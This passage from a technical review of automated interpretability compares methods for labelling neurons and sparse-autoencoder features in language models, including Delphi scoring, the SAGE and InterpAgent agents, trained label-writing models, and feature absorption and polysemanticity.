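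Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 0.3%, had scores of at least 0.8. OpenAI's web summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, adds that most of these were not very interesting. According to Atkinson and Feucht, neurons in layer 10 had an average score of 0.147 on a mix of strongly activating and random texts. When the researchers instead searched for directions in the same layer that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718. The search repeatedly wrote an explanation and then adjusted the direction to fit it, so a high score was partly built in. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-4's explanations were poor partly because many neurons had no simple description.

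Bills and colleagues also tried a method closer to an agent. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation, which raised the scores. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) later applied simulation to vision neurons, using SigLIP as the simulator, and found that existing explanations scored poorly.

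A separate audit of the original explanations, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), produced less favourable results. It tested whether each neuron activated on all the text that fitted its explanation and on nothing else, and used interventions to test whether the neuron carried the concept in the model's computation. Even the explanations with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect.

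### Why a broad explanation can score too well

EleutherAI, a research group that works on automated explanations, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Simulation scoring tends to give the broad explanation a higher score.

For example, suppose the scoring texts contain 100 tokens. The feature has an activation of 1 on four instances of "stop", two after "don't" and two after "won't", and 0 on every other token. If the texts contain no other "stop", the broad explanation predicts every activation correctly and scores 1. The narrow one predicts only two of the four and scores 0.70. If we add another 100 tokens that include "stop" four times in contexts that don't activate the feature, the broad explanation's score drops to 0.70, the same as the narrow one's.

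Random text seldom contains the sentences needed to tell whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the dataset, so a random sample of non-activating text is very diverse and unlikely to contain the relevant word often. An agent can write a test sentence itself, such as "The bus will stop here."

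### Detection and fuzzing

The same paper introduced a cheaper one-shot pipeline for SAE features, released as the Delphi library. It runs the target model on 10 million tokens and selects 40 activating examples per feature, each 32 tokens long. Llama 3.1 70B writes an explanation from these examples. Another copy of Llama then scores the explanation by answering yes-or-no questions instead of predicting a number for every token.

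In **detection**, the scorer reads the explanation and a passage and decides whether the passage activates the feature. In **fuzzing**, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. Detection tests whether the explanation identifies the right kind of passage, while fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right tokens. Each feature is tested on 100 activating examples, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones, so guessing scores about 0.5. In one set of experiments, the median explanation scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while randomly assigned explanations scored 0.51 on both.

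The same explanation can score very differently depending on the method. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the verbs when they were marked, but such verbs are so common that the explanation was little help in predicting which passages would activate the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to tell marked links from other marked text, while simulation also required it to predict which part of the address was active. People's ratings of 81 explanations agreed best with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

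The pipeline's main attraction is its low cost. The researchers estimated that explaining a million features would cost $200, or $0.0002 each. MAIA cost about $0.65 per neuron when Oikarinen and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50, more than 3,000 times as much. Scoring explanations costs more than generating them. With Llama as the scorer, the researchers estimated $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 and $18,700 for the two forms of simulation.

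This makes Delphi a hard baseline for agents to beat. An agent is worth its price only if its experiments find things that 40 examples don't show. There is some reason to think they could, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations scored little better than Llama's from the same kind of evidence, and both scored similarly to a human's. The researchers had not tuned the prompts for Claude, but the result suggests that the evidence limits these explanations at least as much as the explainer does.

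### A minimal pair for "buffer"

One feature in the Delphi paper shows where a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single word, would help. Given only the strongest exemplars, the explainer described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it described words for separation, such as buffers, zones or cushions, and also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The second description scored higher on detection, 0.93 against 0.74.

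A wider sample doesn't always help. For a feature about food, it produced a vague description of function words that scored 0.54 on detection, while the strongest exemplars gave a description that scored 0.89. And for the buffer feature, even the better description leaves a question open. A semantic hypothesis is that the feature responds to things that separate or protect. A lexical hypothesis is that it responds to words beginning with "buff". The word "buffer" fits both, so more exemplars with that word can't decide between them. These invented sentences can:

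| Test sentence | If semantic | If lexical |
|---|---|---|
| The trees are a **buffer** against the wind. | active | active |
| The trees are a **shield** against the wind. | active | inactive |
| My brother is a history **buff**. | inactive | active |
| My brother is a history **fan**. | inactive | inactive |

The agent measures the activation on the word in bold. If only "shield" activates the feature, the result supports the semantic hypothesis, and if only "buff" does, it supports the lexical one. If both activate it, the feature has two triggers, as the better description suggests. The agent uses the sentence with "fan" to check that the word "history" isn't responsible.

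If neither activates it, both hypotheses are too broad, and the feature may respond only to the token "buffer". This is plausible because a tokeniser may treat "buffer" and "buff" as unrelated tokens. Comparing "He is a harmless old buffer" with "He is a harmless old man" can test this. In British slang an old buffer is an elderly man, so the first sentence keeps the exact word but drops the idea of protection.

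One replacement is rarely enough, because "shield" has its own associations, such as knights and police. The agent should also try "screen", "barrier" and "cushion". If the activation stays high for all of them, their shared meaning is the most likely explanation.

### Triggers further back in the text

A minimal pair only works if the agent knows which word to change. Exemplars show where a unit is active, but the cause may be elsewhere in the input. This problem is milder in vision. MILAN's neuron for grass near animals, for example, depends on something outside the grass, but the animal is in the same picture. In text, the cause could be a name or an instruction several paragraphs earlier. Delphi's researchers expected their 32-token examples to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text, and left those for future work.

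Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a pipeline for labelling attribution graphs, measured how often the cause is nearby. They calculated how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(i)}}.$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the vector for input token $i$, and $m$ is the neuron's activation. The derivative measures how sensitive the activation is to a small change in the token's vector, and multiplying it by the vector estimates the token's contribution.

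The researchers chose 128 MLP neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took 1,000 web documents, cut each to its first 128 tokens and found every neuron's 20 strongest exemplars. They calculated what share of the attribution went to the eight preceding tokens. Those eight tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and their share kept falling in deeper layers.

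The measurement has limits. In later layers, most of the attribution went to a special token at the start of the text. The researchers excluded this token, so the reported shares cover only the remaining attribution. They suspect it matters because attention heads tend to put much of their weight on it. Their gradient method also treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it misses how an earlier word can change where a head attends. They measured neurons, so the figures may differ for SAE features. None of these limits suggests that a short window is safer, and because the texts had at most 128 tokens, the measurement couldn't detect any longer dependence.

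An agent should search for the trigger before naming it. It can remove or replace earlier words one at a time and see when the activation falls, or calculate attributions first and edit only the words with large contributions. A 32-token exemplar may well contain the responsible word, but only the active token is highlighted, so a one-shot labeller has to guess which word it is.

### What the unit does to the output

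Even knowing everything that activates a unit may leave its purpose unclear. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help the model count sentences. The neuron's exemplars would be the same in either case.

The usual shortcut is to list the tokens whose scores a unit directly raises most. A program finds them by multiplying the unit's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores. This captures only the direct effect on the next token, so the list may be irrelevant if later layers transform the signal or an attention head carries it to a later position.

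Arora and colleagues found that early neurons often affect predictions at later positions. For 100 documents, they calculated how much every MLP neuron contributed to the correct next token at each position, then located the top contributor in each layer. In layer 0, it was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time. Such a neuron may have its main effect several words later, on a token that looks unrelated to the one where it was active. They use the term "locality bias" for the assumption that the token where a unit is active is enough to explain it. Explanations based on exemplars and those based on top output words both rely on this assumption.

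Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a related pattern in SAE features. They compared each feature's encoder weights (what activates it) and decoder weights (what it adds to the residual stream) with the vectors for individual tokens, and counted how many features matched a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in early layers matched groups of input tokens, but almost none matched groups of output tokens. By the final layer, more than half matched output groups. They set the cut-offs for a match by inspection, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

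For this model, top output words are least useful in early layers. Matches with input tokens disappear after the first third of the layers, so a particular word is unlikely to trigger a later feature. Liu and Deng also point out that a feature can steer attention from one position to another without matching any recognisable token on either side, in which case neither kind of word list would explain it.

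Descriptions can also start from a feature's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* tested two ways to do this. One uses the feature's top output words. The other amplifies the feature and records which tokens' probabilities change most, so it can also capture effects that pass through later layers. These descriptions were often more abstract than those based on exemplars, and combining the two sometimes suggested a meaning that neither gave alone. For example, one feature activates on phrases about bidding and promotes words about war, which together suggest competition and conflict.

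The Delphi paper offers a way to score such descriptions. The researchers steer the target model with the feature, let it generate text, and ask whether this text makes the explanation $z$ more probable to a scoring model than ordinary text from the same prompt does:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big].$$

They compare features only at the same steering strength, measured by how much the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Strong enough steering can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which is easy to describe but reveals little about the feature's normal role. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high scores. The relationship was weak, but it suggests that the paper's "reputation" feature is not an isolated case.

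## How does an agent work out what a sparse-autoencoder feature responds to?

One-shot labelling stops at an explanation that fits the exemplars. SAGE and InterpAgent also test several explanations on new text, and both report better labels than one-shot methods. The evidence for SAGE is fairly good, although one of its two scores closely resembles a test it runs during its own search. InterpAgent's win rates are about chance level or lower.

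### SAGE: four explanations tested in parallel

Han and colleagues divided SAGE's work into four roles and used GPT-5 for all of them. The explainer proposes explanations, the designer writes test text, the analyser interprets the activations, and the reviewer decides whether the evidence is sufficient. An investigation has five steps:

1. SAGE retrieves the feature's ten strongest exemplars from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with their exemplars and automatic labels.
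2. The explainer lists patterns in the exemplars and proposes four explanations. Its prompt asks for specific claims ("English -tion suffixes", not "English words") and for at least one negative control.
3. For each explanation, SAGE writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. It runs the target model on the text and records the activation.
4. The analyser decides what happens to the explanation, and the loop repeats until SAGE has accepted or rejected all of them or runs out of turns.
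5. The reviewer combines the accepted explanations into a final label.

The fourth step has four possible outcomes:

- **Accept:** the text activated the feature strongly, as predicted.
- **Reject:** repeated tests produced little activation or kept contradicting the explanation.
- **Refine:** the prediction was partly right, so SAGE rewrites the explanation and tests the new version. For example, "technical terms" might become "technical discussions in formal contexts".
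- **Refute:** the result contradicted the prediction, but SAGE keeps the explanation for now and tries a different text. Despite the name, this outcome is a second chance.

SAGE keeps a record of every explanation, test text and activation, and uses it to write later tests. Before the final label, the reviewer checks that each explanation has been tested at least two or three times, and it can request more tests. After three such reviews, SAGE must conclude with the evidence it has.

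The reviewer's prompt specifies extra test sentences of only three to ten words. Short sentences are easy to control, but they can't show whether a feature responds to something several sentences earlier. This matters most in deeper layers, where Arora and colleagues found that nearby tokens explain less of a neuron's activation.

### A feature for "can't" but not "won't"

One of SAGE's examples is feature 24625 of a transcoder on layer 23 of Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia's one-shot label described it as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". This is a reasonable guess from text that contains "can't", but it implies that the feature should also respond to other negative contractions.

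The feature had zero activation on SAGE's second test, which contained "won't", and on its tenth, which contained "don't". SAGE finally labelled the feature an "English 'can't' contraction suffix detector" and added that it is active on the "'t" after "can". If the tokeniser also splits off "'t" in "won't" and "don't", the comparison is well controlled, because only the fragment before the "'t" changes. Exemplars alone could not have supplied this evidence, because they never include texts with zero activation.

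SAGE found similar limits to what other features respond to. For one in Gemma-2-2B, the one-shot label was roughly right: synchronisation in multithreaded code, especially locks. SAGE confirmed that locking code in several programming languages activated the feature, then found that "He turned the lock on the door" did not. For a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, the one-shot label described land-based habitats and animals, but SAGE found that the feature mainly detected the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. As in the "buffer" example, the choice was between a semantic and a lexical explanation.

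More precise labels are not always easier to use. SAGE described one feature as an "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy", which apparently means it responds to word fragments ending in "m", and more strongly when certain vowels come before the "m". Both of Han and colleagues' scores depend on language models reading the labels, so they don't measure whether a person would understand a label.

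### How much better are SAGE's labels?

The first score is generative accuracy. A language model reads only the label and writes $N$ sentences, $s_1$ to $s_N$. The score is the share of sentences whose highest activation, $a(s_i)$, exceeds half the highest activation in the ten exemplars, $a_{\max}$:

$$\text{generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a(s_i) > 0.5\,a_{\max}\big].$$

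The second, predictive accuracy, is the average simulation score on held-out texts, which include high, medium and low activations.

Han and colleagues tested ten random features from each of four layers in each of three target models, 120 features in all. The largest relative gain in the study was in generative accuracy at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, where SAGE scored 0.67 and Neuronpedia's one-shot labels scored 0.12. Predictive accuracy at that layer was 0.68 for SAGE and 0.52 for Neuronpedia. The table gives averages over the four layers of each model.

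| Target model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE had higher generative accuracy in all 12 layers and higher predictive accuracy in 11, with a tie in the twelfth. The sample was only ten features per layer and the results have no margins of error, but their direction is consistent. GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels from the same exemplars, so a difference in underlying models can't explain the gain, as it could with MAIA and MILAN.

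SAGE led by an average of 0.28 in generative accuracy but only 0.07 in predictive accuracy, partly because generative accuracy is almost the same test SAGE uses to choose its labels. During the loop, SAGE writes text from an explanation and rejects the explanation if the text repeatedly fails to activate the feature. Before scoring begins, it has therefore removed many labels that would score badly. The scoring sentences are new, so the result still has value, but the test can't detect triggers that a label leaves out. If a feature responds equally to "can't", "won't" and "don't", a label that mentions only "can't" could still get a perfect score.

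Predictive accuracy has the opposite weakness, because broad labels such as "negative contractions" tend to score better in simulation. In most of the published examples, SAGE improved a label by narrowing it, so generative accuracy probably overstates SAGE's advantage and predictive accuracy probably understates it.

Han and colleagues also leave unclear how much of the gain comes from the experiments, because they did not test a version of SAGE that proposes four explanations and combines them without seeing any new activations. Their only ablation, as described, varied the number of initial explanations. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with 5 explanations, 0.664 with 10 and 0.667 with 15. They chose 10 as the default because 15 added little accuracy and used 19% more tokens per turn. Yet they also report that the main experiments used four explanations and ten exemplars, so they may have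 varied the exemplars instead. Either way, the result doesn't separate the value of testing from the value of a longer and more careful answer. The "can't" example is better evidence for the value of testing, because the decisive facts were activations that SAGE had to measure.

### InterpAgent's FeatureExplainer

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* describes a loop with more elaborate scoring. InterpAgent's explaining part, FeatureExplainer, begins with one or more explanations of a feature. For each, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and measures the activation on all 24. It then calculates seven metrics:

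- Detection and fuzzing, adapted from EleutherAI's Delphi pipeline.
- A "surprisal" score, which compares how well a language model thinks activating and non-activating texts fit the explanation.
- Embedding similarity, which makes the same comparison using numerical representations of the texts' meaning.
- A language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the explanation captures the strongest exemplars.
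- A p-value and an effect size, Cohen's $d$, for the difference in activation between positive texts and controls.

FeatureExplainer ranks the explanations on each metric and averages the ranks. It then revises an explanation based on where it did worst. For instance, a poor detection score suggests that the explanation is too broad. It repeats this process for a fixed number of rounds, or until the best explanation stops changing and new controls reveal no more counterexamples.

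The controls are an advantage over SAGE's basic test, which needs only one text that should activate the feature. But controls are useful only if they resemble the positive texts. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) therefore searches for negative sentences that are similar to the positive ones, and these were better at exposing false explanations.

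### A feature for informal French

In one example, FeatureExplainer corrected the one-shot label for L0_F9004, a feature from the first layer of a Gemma 2 model. The label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. This was the right topic, but the label didn't mention that the feature responds to informal French. All four refined explanations did mention French. The one-shot label had an effect size of 0, so texts written to fit it activated the feature no more than the controls did. The best refined explanation had an effect size of 2.53, so texts written to fit it had an average activation about 2.5 standard deviations higher than the controls.

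The same example raises doubts about the ranking. The four refined explanations nearly paraphrase one another, and all describe informal French in discussions of technology. Yet their effect sizes ranged from 2.53 down to −0.72, and the negative value means the controls activated the feature more than the positive texts did. This spread probably reflects the particular sentences FeatureExplainer wrote for each explanation.

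Some of the other metrics are weak too. Detection uses only five activating and five non-activating texts, so the one-shot label's 0.89 and the refined explanations' 1.00 differ by a single text. Fuzzing has a more serious flaw. FeatureExplainer marks one or two *random* tokens in an activating text, rather than the active ones, and counts how often a language model agrees that they caused the activation. Given an accurate explanation, the model should often disagree, which lowers the score, so this version of fuzzing favours vague explanations.

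### Do the refined explanations really win?

To test the whole loop, the researchers had a language model write a one-shot explanation for each feature and then used FeatureExplainer to refine it for up to four rounds. They ranked all the explanations with the seven metrics. A refined explanation came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers concluded that refinement consistently outperformed the one-shot baseline.

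However, one baseline explanation was competing with as many as four refined ones. If all five were equally good and chance decided the winner, a refined explanation would come first 80% of the time. The paper's appendix reports how often the explanation from each round won:

| Explainer and layer | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 60 |
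| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% | 1,500 |

The one-shot explanation won for 10 of 60 features with Claude (12 expected by chance) and 62 of 300 with Gemini (60 expected by chance). With GPT-4o mini, it won almost twice as often as expected by chance, and more often than the explanation from any single round. A typical refined explanation from GPT-4o mini was therefore probably worse than the original.

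The researchers suggest that most of the improvement comes in the first one or two rounds. But the one-shot explanation wins more often than it would if round 1 usually corrected a fault and later rounds kept the correction. Later rounds don't win steadily more often either. Claude's wins increase slightly, from 10 features in round 1 to 14 in round 4, while Gemini's on layer 13 fall from 27% to 13%.

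The 80% benchmark depends on how the scores vary. If the four refined explanations were so similar that their scores rose and fell together, they would behave more like a single competitor and win closer to 50% of the time by chance. An 80% win rate would then be good evidence of improvement. But very similar explanations of the French feature received very different scores, which suggests that the scores don't rise and fall together. Refinement may also improve the explanations of some features and worsen those of others, which an overall win rate would hide.

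The metrics should, if anything, have favoured the refined explanations, because FeatureExplainer uses them to decide what to revise and the researchers then used the same metrics to choose the best explanation. A fairer test would compare the one-shot explanation with only the final refined one, on new text and with a score not used in the refinement. The published results show that FeatureExplainer can correct an individual bad label, but there is no good evidence that its labels are better on average.

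### Features that resist one-shot explanation

An agent may be most useful for features that one-shot methods explain badly. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) tests the idea that some features look uninterpretable only because nobody has run follow-up experiments on them. Its agents form hypotheses, test them on new sequences and revise them based on the activations. On SAE features that were hard to interpret, the agents' explanations had 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than those from existing automated methods. The agents also found that a feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers was active on tokens that express conceptual parallelism.

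The gain is modest, similar in size to SAGE's average gain in predictive accuracy, but it supports the view that one-shot studies underestimate how many features people could understand. However, features selected for their low one-shot scores will tend to score higher on any second attempt, because some of the low scores were due to bad luck. A second one-shot attempt is therefore a useful control in comparisons on hard features.

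Running experiments doesn't always improve an agent's scores. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model only matched Delphi's scores.

### Training a model to read features directly

A rival approach is to insert the feature's direction into a language model and ask the model what it means. This requires no exemplars or experiments when the explanation is produced. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) did this with a model that had not been trained to explain features. They gave it a prompt such as "What does X mean?" and replaced the residual stream at X with a scaled copy of the feature's direction.

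Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models specifically for this task. Their prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and they add the feature's direction $v$ to the residual stream at the last four tokens:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $h_s$ is the original vector at position $s$, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the vectors at those positions, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The researchers trained only the parts of the model after the insertion point, so that the direction would keep its original meaning. The trained model then writes a label of at most 15 tokens.

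The training labels came from Neuronpedia, and Meng and colleagues found that many were unusable. They inspected 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern in the strongest exemplars for 155 of them. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label. They therefore used a language model to filter out doubtful features and labels, and trained on up to 48,000 of the remaining pairs.

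The results were scored by reference agreement, the share of features for which a language model judged the new label to match Neuronpedia's. The best model, based on Gemma 3 27B, scored 52.3% on features that met the standard for training data and 56.1% on features that met a stricter one. It reached 80.5% on a set of features with low index numbers, which the SAE's own training method prioritises. Without training, the same model scored between 1.2% and 2.5%. Scores were lower for smaller models and later layers. At layer 53 of the 27B model, agreement on the stricter set was at most 24.5%.

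These scores are hard to compare with SAGE's. The judge accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference, so it could count "negative contractions" as a match for "can't", which is the error that SAGE corrected. The test sets also exclude features without a clear pattern, which were the majority in the manual check. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a label derived from exemplars doesn't show that either label is correct.

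The researchers argue that explanations based on exemplars are superficial, and that their model examines the feature itself. This is only partly convincing, because the model learned its task by imitating labels based on exemplars. It also receives only the decoder direction, not the encoder weights that determine what activates the feature. Still, two results suggest that it does more than repeat memorised labels. When the researchers inserted the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, the model produced "love of coffee". For another feature, Neuronpedia's label was about lasting or eternal states, while the trained model produced "forever", the word on which the feature was consistently most active.

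### Moving the experiments into training

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, added activation tests to this approach, but during training. They first taught a model to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. The model then wrote several candidate labels for each new feature, and another language model wrote texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's score was the highest activation that any of its texts produced:

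$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t.$$

Here $e$ is the candidate label, $T_e$ is its set of texts, and $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. For each feature, the researchers paired the best candidate with a plausible one that scored lower. They used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the better label, then repeated the process once with candidates from the improved model.

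SAEExplainer was tested on two layers in each of three target models. On SAGE's generative accuracy, one of several scores used, its labels averaged 49% over the six layers. Neuronpedia labels averaged 43% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, 41% with GPT-5 and 27% with the default GPT-4o mini. Using a better one-shot labeller therefore closed most of the gap between the default labels and SAEExplainer's.

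As with SAGE, generative accuracy is close to what SAEExplainer was optimising, since both the score and the training reward depend on text written from the label. SAEExplainer's lead over GPT-5 was smaller, about three percentage points, on a separate measure of how well a label captures activating inputs. It led by about five points on a measure of whether the label reflects the feature's effect on the output. The five-point lead is more independent evidence, because the training reward never measured effects on the output, and it makes sense for a model that reads the decoder direction.

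A weakness of the reward is that it keeps only the highest activation, so irrelevant details in a label don't lower the reward as long as one of the label's texts activates the feature strongly. For a feature related to the programming language Dart, SAEExplainer's label listed a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. A text that included all of them had an activation of 136, well above the feature's previously recorded maximum of 81. The label describes a very effective way to activate the feature, but it doesn't show which of the details are necessary. MAIA had a similar problem when it concentrated on images that set new activation highs.

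No study compares these trained models directly with an agent. On average, SAGE beat GPT-5's one-shot labels by 28 percentage points in generative accuracy, and SAEExplainer beat them by 8. The difference might mean that testing each feature individually works better than learning from past tests, but the two studies used different target models and features. Meng and colleagues could not compare their model with SAEExplainer either, because the target models differed and He and colleagues had not released the trained SAEExplainer models.

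### What the experiments cost

InterpAgent's developers measured its running time and cost on 26 features with GPT-4o mini. A one-shot explanation took one model call and 7 seconds, and cost $0.0002. FeatureExplainer took 13 calls and about three minutes, and cost $0.0061, roughly 30 times as much. The developers estimated that FeatureExplainer would cost $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4. That estimate may be too low, because the same method gave $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the measured cost. SAGE used at least 26,500 tokens in one turn of its loop, more than FeatureExplainer's average of 16,867 for an entire feature.

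A trained model is much cheaper to use, since each label requires only a short prompt and a few words of output. Meng and colleagues' 27B model also worked on a second SAE from the same layer without further training, and agreed with the reference labels for about 65% of features in the two general test sets. The main expense is preparing the training data, and Meng and colleagues suggest that agents could supply better labels for it. At the estimated GPT-5.4 price, labeling 48,000 features with FeatureExplainer would cost about $6,000, or perhaps three times that if the estimate is as far off as it was for GPT-4o mini.

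## What happens when a feature has several meanings, or no clean one?

SAGE and InterpAgent both look for the description that best fits a feature, which assumes that a good description exists. SAEs were supposed to make that assumption safe by giving each concept its own feature, but their training loss does not measure meaning. If two unrelated concepts rarely occur together, one feature may represent both, as one neuron can. The loss can also spread a single concept over several features, some of which may then have odd exceptions.

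### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs spread a concept over several features. Their task, naming the first letter of a word, has answers that are easy to check. They mostly used Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, a public family of SAEs.

**Feature splitting** happens when a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. "Mathematics" might split into algebra and geometry, for example. One SAE had a feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" (7112) and another for those that start with a capital "L" (7657). Splitting does little harm to labelling, because each part still has a clear description.

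**Feature absorption** is harder to notice. A feature for a general concept stays inactive on certain examples because a more specific feature represents the concept there. For example, feature 6510 in another SAE seems to detect words that start with "s", and it identifies them fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But it is inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active there instead.

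The researchers tested whether feature 1085 also carried information about the first letter of "short". Removing the feature greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. They then deleted the part of the feature's direction that stands for "starts with S" and repeated the test, which now had no significant effect, so the earlier drop had come from the letter information.

The sparsity penalty explains why absorption occurs. Suppose $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that stand for "starts with S" and "short". On the word "short", the target model's activations contain $s + t$. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature with the combined direction needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild the same vector:

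$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}} = s + t.$$

The combined feature's penalty is about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours it and leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short". The same reduction in penalty is possible whenever one concept always implies another. In a toy experiment with four features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

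The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and their results suggest that changing an SAE's size or sparsity isn't enough to remove it. Two years later, in *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) were still trying to reduce both problems with an SAE designed to learn hierarchies of concepts.

Absorption can mislead an agent that studies one feature at a time. If it tests feature 6510 on "short", the zero activation counts against the label "starts with S". The agent might then add exceptions until the label is a list with no obvious logic. The real explanation involves feature 1085, which the agent never measured. The agent could find such features by checking what else is active on the text where the label failed. But activity patterns alone can also mislead it, since Cao and colleagues found that searching for features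 that are active only when another is active often pairs unrelated concepts.

### Giving a feature several labels

When a feature responds to unrelated patterns, an agent can list them. MAIA's prompt instructed it to do this using "OR". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses a fixed pipeline instead. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's or feature's activations and sorts them into five groups by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. If the five labels are very different, PRISM treats the neuron or feature as polysemantic. OpenAI researchers had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

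Requiring five labels for every neuron can be as misleading as requiring one. PRISM tested each label by generating texts to fit it and measuring how often these activated the neuron more than control texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five labels scored 0.85 on average, but the mean over all five was only 0.65, which suggests that many of the labels predict little. Picking the best of five also makes even random labels look useful, since labels taken at random from other neurons scored 0.65 by that measure and 0.52 when all five were averaged.

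*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* also argues that automated explanations are too broad and neglect polysemanticity. Besides the closely matched negative sentences described earlier, it introduces a structured format that splits each explanation into components, and a tree-based method that refines explanations step by step. Both improved the explanations. Separate components should also help an agent, because the agent can test or correct one proposed meaning without rewriting the others.

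SAGE can accept more than one of its explanations. InterpAgent has an explicit rule for when one label is inadequate. It flags a feature as polysemantic if at least two explanations meet all of these conditions:

- They rank well enough across the seven metrics and have a high enough coherence score.
- A judge model considers them different in meaning.
- Neither dominates the other, which would mean doing at least as well on every metric and better on at least one.

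InterpAgent then reports all the competing explanations with their scores.

### Code, medicine or something else?

Feature L4_F12773, from layer 4 of a Gemma 2 model, triggered this flag. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* presents two competing interpretations of the feature, one as code and equations and the other as technical or scientific writing. The table shows the three best-ranked explanations. The one-shot label was about medical research, and the third explanation came from the first round of refinement.

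| Metric | Code and equations | Medical research | Pharmacology and geometry, especially compound or hyphenated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.29 | 2.57 | 3.36 |
| Detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Embedding similarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Surprisal | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Language model's rating | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| p-value | < 0.001 | 0.064 | < 0.001 |
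| Effect size (Cohen's $d$) | 13.07 | 0.99 | 8.54 |

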